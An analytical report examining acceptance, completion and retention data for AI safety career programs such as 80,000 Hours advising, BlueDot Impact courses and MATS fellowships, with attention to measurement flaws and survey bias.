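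Newsletter subscribers have already heard much of the case for working on AI, so newcomers might react differently. 80,000 Hours could instead vary what first-time visitors see on its website, which had 6.6 million visits in 2024. However, someone who came back on another device might see a different version.

When places are limited, comparing the two emails can also exaggerate the warning's benefit to the field. If a fellowship has 100 places and the warning brings in ten more successful applicants, they may displace ten people who received the other email. An online course that can add groups to meet demand would largely avoid this problem at admission, but its graduates may still compete for the same jobs.

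Finally, the program would need to find out where people ended up without relying on their replies, because those who left the field may be less likely to answer. It could check professional profiles and staff pages for everyone who applied and a random sample of those who didn't. It would have applications and reviewers' scores within a couple of months, and employment figures after two years. An organisation that expects AGI by 2030 might reasonably act on the scores without waiting for the employment figures.

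## Who applied, and who was accepted?

No program appears to have run that experiment, but several have published how many people applied and how many they accepted. Their acceptance rates aren't directly comparable, because some offer a career call, others an online course or a paid fellowship.

| Program | Period | Applications | Calls or places | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours advising | 2020 | 909 | 284 calls | 31% |
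| 80,000 Hours advising | 2021 | 2,193 | 831 calls | 38% |
| 80,000 Hours advising | 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 calls | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours advising | 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 calls | 19% |
| 80,000 Hours advising | 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 calls | 14% |
| BlueDot's alignment course | Early 2022 | 450 | 342 offers | 76% |
| MATS | Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 accepted | 15% |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 fellows | 15% |
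| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

The last row comes from an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, in which MATS (2026) examined five rounds of applications to help plan the next one. The analysis is much more detailed than MATS's public pages. One of those pages, *Summer 2026*, gives a planned cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which is consistent with 126 offers. The analysis's written conclusions sometimes contradict its tables, and when they do, the tables are more reliable.

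Applications to 80,000 Hours rose by 158% from 2021 to 2022 and by 67% from 2022 to 2024. This growth came before the 2025 focus on AGI, so the new strategy can't have caused it, though earlier messages about AI may have contributed.

The number of calls is a poor guide to demand because 80,000 Hours says staffing is the main limit on how many it can hold. Calls peaked in 2023. The organization has also raised its bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. It would have needed almost 3,600 calls in 2024 to match the 2021 ratio. Becoming more selective made little difference to how useful callers found the service, which they rated 5.98 out of 7 on average in 2021 and 6.03 in 2024.

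The advising share in the table only approximates an acceptance rate, because some people have more than one call and others may get an offer and never book. 80,000 Hours has also begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply.

80,000 Hours planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year. In May, it advertised for up to three more advisers, who would each hold 10 to 12 calls a week. The number of calls could therefore rise sharply even if fewer people applied.

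BlueDot's 76% is for the round that Ngo advertised for early 2022, before BlueDot was a separate organisation. The course cost £440 per student, so an extra place was cheap as long as someone could lead the discussion. (The founders struggled to find enough facilitators that year.)

BlueDot Impact's newer figures mostly count participants. Its history lists 900 people trained next to 2023 and 3,500 next to 2024, but doesn't make clear whether these are yearly or running totals. BlueDot's undated post *Announcing Incubator Week v2* mentions "over 2,000 applications", apparently to the AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses together. These figures don't give an acceptance rate because the participants and applications come from different periods. Even a proper rate would depend heavily on where BlueDot had advertised, as its March 2024 round showed.

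MATS has become much harder to get into since it first opened applications to everyone. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, about 15% in 2023, 4.3% in summer 2025 and 5.7% in summer 2026, when it ran its largest cohort so far. The 2025 and 2026 rates both count everyone who entered the first stage, and by that measure MATS became slightly less selective in 2026. Among people who completed every stage in summer 2025, the rate was about 7%.

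People who apply to more SPAR projects are more likely to get a place. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. The most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five. SPAR encourages people to apply widely, and more attempts must help to some extent, but people who apply to more projects may also be better qualified. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports signs of this in 2026. People who applied to more mentors tended to have higher skills scores, and the extra applications made little difference after accounting for those scores.

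### Education and experience

According to *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, 80,000 Hours' advisers most want to talk to people who make social impact a main career goal, could excel in a demanding job, and are "open to considering the possibility of rapid AI progress". Students and people late in their careers can both apply. Since the change of strategy, applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI have faced a higher bar. Even if the applicants were the same as before, a larger share of the people who get calls would therefore be mainly interested in AI.

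Software now does part of the sorting, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from more than 20,000 applications its staff had reviewed by hand. When 80,000 Hours is highly confident that the software's decision matches what staff would have decided, it can let that decision stand without further review. It checks the system periodically, and applicants can ask for another review. Because the system is designed to match past decisions, it will tend to repeat any preferences that shaped them.

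BlueDot estimated from CVs and application forms that 18 of the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 course, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. At least 85 others had written in their applications that they wanted to. Close to a third of those accepted, then, either worked in the field or hoped to before the course began.

By March 2024, BlueDot was choosing participants mainly by their answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals over high-school students. Jones later looked up a few rejected applicants and, based on what they had gone on to do, thought BlueDot probably should have accepted them. This was too small a sample to estimate how common such mistakes were.

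MATS has published more about its applicants. The education figures below come from its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The share of women is calculated from the counts in its *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, excluding people who did not state their gender.

| Round | Completed applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
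| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | Not recorded |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The pool was becoming more educated up to winter 2026, which contradicts the written summary of the same figures. The 8% doctoral share for summer 2026 looks like a data error. The education figures for that round add up to only 75%, and if the missing 25% were all at doctoral level, the true share would be 33%.

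The increase in applications between summer 2025 and summer 2026 may also be partly due to a difference in who was counted. If the 1,454 people counted in 2025 had completed every stage, that summer's two acceptance rates imply that around 2,400 entered the first stage. The 2026 figure of 2,210 seems to include everyone who entered the first stage. If so, applications may not have grown that year.

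Women's share of applicants rose in each round. In summer 2026, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men met the mentors' standard, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Women had done slightly better than men in two of the previous three rounds.

Almost half of the people MATS accepted for its winter 2023–24 cohort were students. Of the whole cohort, 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one, 30% had reached master's level, and 41% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. But many were already committed to the field. When MATS asked what they would most likely have done that winter without the program, 24% chose alignment research on their own and 13% chose alignment research with a mentor.

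### How MATS chose 126 people

In the summer 2026 round, applicants began by describing their background, experience and motivation and choosing one or more research tracks. MATS then used a language model to screen out anyone who clearly fell short. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, this removed only about 10% of applicants and left 1,991.

The next stage was much more selective. Language models scored each applicant's materials against set criteria, and only 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. Mentors assessed 519 of them more closely, usually through an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 were put on the waiting list.

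About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, where people run experiments on AI systems. For that track, MATS calculated a skills score:

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance: people whose research was close to a mentor's subject kept their full score, people in neighbouring fields kept 85% of it, and people in distant fields kept 60%.

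MATS tells applicants that it doesn't require experience in AI safety, and in its autumn 2026 call it wrote that it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". But under the formula, an applicant with no machine-learning engineering skill could lose up to 17.5% of the maximum score, and one whose research was in a distant field could lose up to another 20%. Mentors seem to have given engineering skill less weight than the formula did. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that the machine-learning score didn't help predict which applicants mentors ranked once the other scores were taken into account.

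Persistence seems to matter too. About 26% of applicants had applied to MATS before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone ranked. MATS concluded that they did better mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages, and that mentors saw little difference after that, but its figures don't really support this. Among people on the empirical track who reached the mentors, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

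These returning applicants may have learned more in the meantime, or just become better at filling in the form. People who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. Adding up applications from several rounds would count many people more than once.

Mentors were also about 12 percentage points more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation than those who didn't, whereas applicants with references from government and policy organisations were less likely to be ranked. References from AI safety organisations may help because mentors trust the referees, or they may reflect relevant work the applicants have already done in the field.

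### The risk-ranking score

MATS also wanted to know whether people were applying for what it considered the right reasons. It asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* calls this a theory-of-change score, after the field's term for an account of how someone's work is meant to reduce AI risk.

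Mentors were more likely to rank applicants who agreed more closely with the reference ranking. They ranked 3.8% of those in the lowest-scoring fifth, 8.4% in the middle fifth and 15.1% in the highest. The highest fifth made up about a third of everyone they ranked.

MATS summarised the relationship using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. A worthless score would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1. The risk-ranking score had an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688), so it carries some information but would be a bad way to choose fellows by itself.

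The skills score did better, with an AUC of 0.82 on the empirical track. That comparison overstates its advantage, because MATS used the skills score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, and hardly anyone could be ranked without reaching them. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68 for the skills score and 0.612 for the risk ranking.

The fall from 0.646 to 0.612 left the score with about three-quarters of its advantage over chance (0.5), and the confidence intervals overlap a great deal. Mentors may well have been favouring people with high scores, or something correlated with high scores. MATS, however, took the fall to mean that the risk ranking had most of its effect before mentors chose.

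One candidate is time spent in the field, but MATS's measures of this were weaker. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in had an AUC of only 0.525. This count is a crude measure of commitment, because somebody who has taken a course, joined a group and attended a workshop scores higher than somebody who has spent two years on one research project. The length of an applicant's involvement had an AUC of 0.597, but MATS could use answers from only 1,235 people.

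A mistake in the application form makes it harder to tell how many MATS applicants came through BlueDot, or whether mentors preferred them. People who reported taking a structured course saw the follow-up questions about research programs, and people who reported a research program saw the ones about courses. Their answers about which course or program they had attended are therefore unreliable unless they had done both.

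The risk-ranking score measures the order in which applicants rank the risks, not how likely they think those risks are, how soon they expect them, or how frightened they are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and expects AGI in 2060 can give the same ranking as someone who puts it at 50% and expects AGI in 2028. The score is therefore not evidence that fear or a short timeline makes someone a better applicant.

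A high score may partly reflect familiarity with the field. An applicant who has worked with AI safety researchers is likely to know which risks they put first and to have relevant research to show a mentor, so the applicant's opinions might have had no effect on the decision. Mentors might also prefer people who agree with them. That would be an objection to the selection process, but it wouldn't show that alarm had made anyone more capable. The score also doesn't show which message first brought someone to MATS, or who read an alarming advert and decided not to apply.

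Mentors who list an applicant are also only predicting that the person will do good work, and MATS's record suggests that this is hard to predict. In three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. A coding test that strongly predicted who got in had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly because only accepted people have ratings, and most of them had already done well on the same measures, which leaves less variation to explain.

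Larger applicant pools haven't brought visibly better ratings either. Mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, while completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. Mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, which could make a rise in ability hard to see. MATS had no ratings yet for the summer 2026 cohort in May, so it couldn't check whether the fellows who had matched its reference ranking did better research.

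## Who finished?

*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 74% of participants in BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course attended the last discussion of the readings, 39% attended the last project session and 36% submitted a project. BlueDot could fairly have called any of these its completion rate. The average drop-out rate was 17%, which suggests that many people who never submitted a project had not formally left.

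BlueDot used yet another rule for certificates. According to Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, it gave one to anyone who attended almost all the learning sessions, even without a project, and to anyone who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot settled the criteria late in the course, and Jones thought announcing them sooner might have motivated participants.

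MATS mostly reports how many fellows go on to its extension, a further period of funded research. A fellow who does the full 12 weeks and then takes a job has finished the program but doesn't count towards that figure. BlueDot's 36% counts people who handed in coursework, so it isn't directly comparable to a MATS extension rate, which counts people who won more funding.

### BlueDot's alignment courses in 2024

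BlueDot ran the alignment course again from June to October 2024. The table compares both rounds with the previous alignment course, in early 2023, and with BlueDot's pandemics course of October 2023.

| Share of participants who | Alignment, early 2023 | Pandemics, October 2023 | Alignment, March 2024 | Alignment, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last learning session | 44% (estimate) | 62% | 74%, later given as 71% | 67% |
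| Attended the last project session | Not given | 35% | 39% | Not given |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | Not given | Not given | 15% | 28% |

These figures are all percentages of participants, without headcounts. It is also unclear whether the total includes people BlueDot removed for missing sessions.

The two retrospectives give different attendance figures for March. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, compares 67% attendance at session 8 in June with 71% in March, but the earlier retrospective puts March attendance at 74% for session 7 and 54% for session 8. The 71% most likely refers to the end of the learning phase, which came at session 7 in March and session 8 in June. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* confirms that the learning phase grew from seven sessions to eight, partly to match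 BlueDot's other courses and partly to cover subjects participants had asked for.

Jones thought the extra week probably caused attendance to fall from 71% to 67%. It may have contributed, but in March attendance fell by only one percentage point between sessions 6 and 7, and Jones had used that drop to argue that a missing session made little difference to comparisons with earlier courses. Another week at the same rate would explain about a quarter of the fall. The fall may also be due to chance. Each course would have needed roughly 1,000 participants for a four-point difference to be statistically significant, and BlueDot received just over a thousand applications for the March round and rejected many of them.

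The rise in project submissions from 36% to 50% is much harder to attribute to chance. It would be statistically significant with about 95 participants on each course, and the March course certainly had more than that, since its participants made 1,052 requests to switch discussion groups. The number of people who submitted a project was about half the number who attended the last learning session in March, and about three-quarters in June.

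BlueDot changed the project phase between the two rounds. In March it reshuffled the discussion groups before the projects began, which several facilitators called a mistake because people had bonded with their first group. In June it kept the groups together, supplied templates for the proposal and the write-up, showed people examples of good projects, and had them set goals and report their progress. Jones suspected these changes helped but wasn't certain which ones did.

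BlueDot had also rewritten its application form and adverts, so the June participants may have been better suited to project work from the start. It had hired judges through a formal process for the first time. Although the judges used a set rubric, the change of judges could explain some of the rise in the share of submitted projects rated high-quality, from 42% to 56%.

Jones also compared the March results with typical completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. That comparison makes BlueDot look better than it should, because BlueDot selects its participants and puts them in small live groups, whereas anyone can enrol in most online courses and then stop taking part.

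The June results don't fit well with the idea that people finish the course because they have absorbed its warnings. Some facilitators thought the course was not clear enough about catastrophic risks. Jones agreed, and wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp how much these risks matter. Half of the participants still submitted a project. For the next round, BlueDot rewrote its marketing copy to focus on the benefits and credibility of the course instead of "something generic about AI".

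### Did the most promising applicants finish more often?

"Strong yes" was the highest rating BlueDot's reviewers gave applicants to the March course. Jones compared the people who got this rating with everyone else BlueDot had accepted on attendance, projects and recommendations.

| Outcome | Rated "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
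| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). To count as high-quality, a project had to be new, well explained, relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to other people, so this was a much stricter test than submitting something.

Based on interviews, Jones suspected that motivation helped the top-rated participants finish, but that having less time cancelled out this advantage. They were often keener to learn and to get into AI safety, but they were also busier. Many had senior jobs, and some saw no need for a course project because they were already doing similar work. Checking this explanation would require comparing people with similar amounts of free time, which BlueDot did not do.

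The ratings are also only a loose measure of motivation. Reviewers looked at several things, including whether an applicant had a clear idea of how they might contribute. An applicant with a clear plan could outscore a more worried applicant without one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people with short timelines or high risk estimates are more likely to finish. It also leaves out everyone BlueDot rejected. Reviewers may be good at spotting people who would have quit in the first week, even if they can't rank the people they let in.

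The facilitators' recommendations support the ratings only modestly, because some facilitators recommended people a good deal more readily than others. Facilitators may also have been impressed by the same things as the reviewers, such as people describing their plans confidently.

Attendance depended more on a participant's stage of life than on the rating. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and missed 1.8 that they were due to attend. Undergraduates attended 5.9 and missed 3.2. High-school students did worst, attending 4.5 and missing 3.4, even though BlueDot had set them a very high bar and tried to select for commitment. Jones's explanations include the regular hours of most jobs and the possibility that professionals who sign up for an online course are more serious about it than the average undergraduate.

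Some of the gap comes from people who never turned up. Excluding them raises the average to 8.5 sessions for professionals and 7.6 for undergraduates, which implies that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates attended no sessions. But 93% of confirmed participants attended their first meeting, so the two sets of figures probably cover different groups.

Projects followed a different pattern, with PhD students having the highest rate of high-quality projects (27%) and postdocs and professors the lowest (6%). Jones found the gap surprising because both groups know how to do research. The reason may be that PhD students have more control over their time.

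Drop-out also varied with how people heard of the course. It was 7% for those who found it through a search engine, 9% for those who came from Rational Animations and 33% for those who came from LinkedIn adverts. People who go looking for a course may be more determined to finish it than people who click on an advert. But the LinkedIn group was small, and those who stayed attended about as regularly as anyone else.

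### BlueDot's newer courses

BlueDot has since separated most of the project work from the reading. The current AGI Strategy course ends with a plan and an optional one-page summary, and people who want to do a technical project can take a separate 30-hour course with weekly mentoring. A completion rate for AGI Strategy would therefore not be comparable with the 36% or the 50%. The five-day version also gives participants much less time to fall ill, change jobs or lose interest than a course that runs for months.

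BlueDot Impact promises a certificate to everyone who completes AGI Strategy but gives no completion rate on the course page. The same page lists "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. The ratio of these figures, 83%, isn't a reliable completion rate because BlueDot doesn't define either group there and may have updated the numbers at different times.

BlueDot Impact says on its home page that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months of completing a course. Converting that to a share of everyone who starts requires the missing completion rate. If 60% of starters graduated, for example, the share would be 15%, not counting anyone who found a role without finishing.

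### MATS fellows and the extension

BlueDot's participants lose almost nothing by leaving. BlueDot considered charging for its courses in 2024 but decided against it, partly because several potentially very strong participants said the cost would stop them from taking part. A MATS fellowship, by contrast, took 40 hours a week in summer 2024. MATS also pays and houses its fellows, so anyone who quits halfway may lose their income and housing. They may also have left a job to join.

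Fellows probably stay for reasons besides pay. After the summer 2023 program, MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have needed, and 35% said they would have come without one. But the survey could not include anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low, and respondents already knew how useful the program had been to them. MATS is also far more selective than BlueDot, so its fellows might be more likely to finish even without the stipend.

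Attendance figures could be misleading in the summer 2023 round of the program, formerly called SERI MATS. Of the 69 people in the training phase, about a quarter went to none of the four discussion groups and only about 15% went to all of them. But many mentors had set their own reading, and some had told people not to prioritize the groups. Sixty people continued to the research phase. The other nine had not necessarily withdrawn, because some mentors had planned from the start to narrow their selection after the training.

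At the end of the research phase, fellows can apply for the extension.

| Cohort | Research phase | Applied to extend | Accepted | Share of applicants accepted | Share of cohort accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |

None of the 36 people in the second extension dropped out or left early. *Applying to MATS* says that, more recently, about 75% of fellows have continued into the extension. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page says that roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got in. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94% of fellows applied.

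The acceptance rate has therefore changed little since 2023, and most of the increase comes from more fellows applying. In 2023 the extension lasted about four months, and MATS considered whether applicants had already secured outside funding. It now lasts six to 12 months and is fully funded. These changes make it more attractive, which could explain the increase even if fellows are no more committed or worried than before.

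MATS does not appear to publish a withdrawal rate for the main program. Such a rate would need a careful definition, because MATS said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* for summer 2024 that it might let people start late or leave early if their circumstances required it.

In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate how strongly their fellows were motivated by achieving good outcomes from AI, and the average was 8.9 out of 10. For the following winter, a comment on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives a median of 8, with 85% of fellows at 6 or above. A score of 5 described somebody who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. Because the scores are so high and so few people are known to have left, these ratings are unlikely to show whether less motivated fellows are more likely to leave.

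### Why did people leave?

Neither BlueDot nor MATS appears to have published a breakdown of participants' reasons for leaving, or compared what those who left and those who stayed believed about AI risk.

BlueDot's retrospectives mention practical obstacles. Facilitators often thought the suggested projects were too ambitious for newcomers and might have put them off. In June, some participants and a facilitator said 20 hours was too little for a substantial project. As attendance fell, BlueDot had to break up groups that had become too small, and their members sometimes had to move to another time.

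Some people did not choose to leave. In March, BlueDot introduced software that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, and a bug made it remove some people by mistake. Other participants were more engaged than they looked. Several skipped the project sessions but met their facilitator one-to-one, and one did a project for a job in national security and couldn't share it.

BlueDot sent the final survey for its March course, with a reminder, to everyone it had accepted, including those who had dropped out early. It asked them what had been most valuable and what "wasn't great". The most common complaint, in 16% of responses, was about technical faults on the course website, which sometimes lost people's written answers. About 3% mentioned the workload or unrealistic reading times, and 1% thought the course focused too much on careers. Jones does not list alarming content among the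 common complaints.

That is only weak evidence that the warnings drove nobody away. Jones does not separate the answers of people who finished from those of people who left, and people who found the subject too distressing or the arguments unconvincing may have left the course and not answered the survey. BlueDot could reduce this non-response bias by asking applicants for their timeline and risk estimate before the course begins, so that it has answers from everyone who later drops out.

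## Who was still in the field later?

Two years after its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot looked up all 342 people it had accepted and judged that 123 of them, or 36%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. The difference between these retention rates is weak evidence of which program does more for the field, because the programs started with different people and counted them in different ways.

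Christopher Clay has also estimated retention across nine fellowships, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* The table sets that estimate beside the others.

| Group | People covered | Share in the field | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course, in 2024 | All 342 accepted | 36% | Roughly full-time work |
| MATS's first four programs, in 2024 | 72 who answered a survey | 78% | Jobs, internships and independent research |
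| MATS's 2024 extension, five months later | 18 who answered, out of 36 | 61% | Full-time work |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | Not stated | 80% | Working "directly" in AI safety or security |
| Nine fellowships | 647 people with LinkedIn profiles | About 80% | Clay's own judgement |

### What BlueDot got for £440 a student

BlueDot's staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They looked up all the alumni, so they could still count people who ignored the survey. This makes non-response much less of a problem than in a survey alone, though they could still have missed people whose work had no public record. They also had to guess at motives from job titles, and because they ran the courses, they had some reason to be generous about whom they counted.

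The 342 people all received offers, but some may never have attended. In 2022, BlueDot relied on facilitators to report attendance, and they mostly didn't. BlueDot therefore can't show whether people who attended every week were more likely to enter the field than people who came once.

At the start, 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety, so the number working in the field rose by 105. (If any of the 18 had left, more than 105 people must have joined.) BlueDot grouped the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans. BlueDot credits the course with helping these 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

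At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000. Dividing by the 105 additional workers gives about £1,430 per person, but this credits the course with everyone who entered the field in those two years, whatever their reason. Dividing by the 20 instead, to count only people who, in BlueDot's view, would otherwise be doing something else, gives about £7,500. If "most" of the 20 means, say, 15, the cost per person rises to about £10,000.

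On the other hand, the £7,500 figure doesn't include any benefit from speeding up the other 85. BlueDot doesn't say how much time they saved, but suppose it was six months each, or 42.5 years of work. If everyone has ten useful years left, the 20 new entrants add 200 years, and speeding people up accounts for 18% of the total benefit. If everyone has only three useful years left, the new entrants add 60 years and the share rises to 41%. Someone with a short timeline should therefore give more weight to how quickly a course moves people who are already interested, relative to how many new people it persuades.

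Neither cost includes what other organisations later spent on the same people. A participant who went on to MATS, for example, received a stipend and housing there. If BlueDot and MATS each divide their own spending by the number of people who ended up in jobs, both count that person in full, and both figures understate the full cost of getting someone into a job.

The claim about the 20 depends on what they planned in January 2022. ChatGPT came out ten months later, and some people who had no interest in AI safety at the start of that year would probably have developed one by 2024 without any course. BlueDot reported no comparison with the 108 of its 450 applicants it had turned down, though looking them up in the same way would have been a partial check. The case for the course would be much stronger if 5% of those with no initial interest had entered the field than if 20% had. Rejected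 applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect, but it would at least show how many people joined the field in those years without it.

### What the MATS surveys can establish

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in the related field of AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent worked on making AI more capable.

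The response rate was 46%, which implies about 156 alumni, 84 of whom did not reply. The 78% in the field amount to 56 people. If none of the 84 had stayed, retention would be 56 out of 156, or 36%. If all of them had, it would be 140 out of 156, or 90%. In general, with a response rate r and a share s of respondents in the field, the true rate lies between

rs and rs + (1 − r)

That range is as wide as the share of alumni who didn't reply, so surveying more alumni would narrow it only if a larger share answered.

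Both ends of the range are implausible, but the true rate could easily be well below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the overall rate would be 57%. Busy researchers with good jobs also ignore surveys, which biases the result somewhat in the other direction. MATS said at the time that it was separately working out where every alumnus had gone, since the information was usually public.

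The 29% doing independent research are the hardest to classify. Some had grants and a clear agenda. Others may have been doing it while they looked for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. If only jobs and internships count, the survey gives 49%, with bounds of 23% and 77%.

MATS looked more closely at the 36 fellows from winter 2023–24 who did the extension, which ended in July 2024. About five months later, 18 of them answered a survey or gave an interview. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 described themselves as independent researchers. Most had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, but no one who had planned to had clearly done so.

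MATS called the unemployment a partial failure on its part to prepare people for what came after the program. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in some people's skills. The 61% in full-time work is lower than the 78% from the earlier cohorts, even though MATS had selected these people twice, first for the fellowship and then for the extension. But the 78% includes people who worked independently, perhaps part-time, and most of those alumni had had longer to find work. With 18 replies, the difference could also be chance. Depending on how many of the 18 people who didn't reply had full-time work, the share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

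### Where the 80% comes from

When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS described the 80% figure differently to different audiences. In an email to language researchers, Dhan limited it to alumni who had graduated before 2025. MATS's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum applied it to alumni in general. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of these were independent researchers with grants, and that about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity.

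The version with the date limit is the most informative because it leaves out people who had just finished or were still in the extension, whom MATS was funding to do AI safety research. Including them would raise the rate without showing that anyone had stayed by choice or found an employer. Kidd's version may cover anyone who has ever had such a job, while the other two cover only people who have one now.

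A copy of MATS's home page stored in August 2026 still gave 80%, although MATS had by then trained more than 527 people. The rate may have stayed the same as the number of alumni grew by at least 18%, or MATS may have repeated an older figure. None of these pages gives a response rate or explains how MATS calculated the 80%. If MATS traced every alumnus through public records, as it said in 2024 that it was doing, the 80% is much stronger evidence than the nearly identical 78%.

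MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned MATS summary analyses 106 of them, but its conclusions don't match its table. The text says 50% to 80% or more of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, while the table shows 83% to 100% for every group. The text also lists contacts and a stronger CV as the program's main benefits, ahead of skills, but skills come first in the table with 32 mentions, followed by the CV with 30 and contacts with 24.

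A worse problem is that the table's rows add up to about 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organisations and about 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 people would have to be at both. Some safety researchers do work at those companies, but four-fifths of respondents is far too many, because a year earlier most alumni who aimed for such jobs were failing to get them. The columns may record something other than current employer, such as where people had applied, or the code may contain a mistake.

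A third of the 106 respondents were also from the summer 2025 cohort, which was finishing the program or starting the extension around the time of the survey. Their answers can't show whether they stayed in the field. In its overview of the same analysis, MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. That advice is sensible, but a table with columns that can't be right doesn't give a reliable upper bound.

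### Clay's 647 fellows

Clay's dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships that can lead straight to a job: 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA, and the rest from Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Instead of relying on replies, Clay went through their profiles by hand and with AI tools, and estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits.

Clay calls the result directional and says it was produced quickly. A commenter surprised by the high figure asked how Clay had defined working in AI safety, and Clay reported having no formal definition and judging by eye. A stricter rule might exclude a machine-learning doctoral student whose thesis is only loosely related to safety, or a consultant with one AI policy client. Someone else applying the same loose standard might also get a different figure.

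The profiles come from LinkedIn, so Clay could include only people who had listed the fellowship there. People who work at AI safety organisations have good reason to list MATS or GovAI, while someone who went back to banking may have left it off or removed it. This resembles non-response bias. If the profiles covered half of all fellows, for example, and 80% of those people were still in the field, the share among all fellows could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The dataset also includes some people who were still in a fellowship and so count as being in the field almost by definition.

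Clay noted that the 80% figure is similar to MATS's, but the two are not fully independent. MATS alumni make up a third of Clay's dataset, and both figures probably rely on the same kind of public profile. Clay agreed with the commenter that it would be surprising if the other eight fellowships kept as many people as MATS did.

Clay's count of fellowships is more reliable, because a profile either lists one or doesn't. After the fellowship that put them in the dataset, 72 people (11.1%) did another. The share was 6.9% for MATS, 10.2% for GovAI and 20.2% for ERA, which suggests that ERA often serves as a step towards other programs. Another 67 people had done an additional fellowship only before it, so 139 (21.5%) had done more than one in total. The real number may be higher, because people are less likely to list junior programs.

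Second fellowships make retention harder to measure, because someone who moves from one temporary program to another stays in the field without finding a job. If all 72 people who took a later fellowship were still in it, and Clay counted them all as retained, removing them would lower the rate from 80% to 69%. Many must have finished and found work by the time of Clay's count, so the true correction is smaller.

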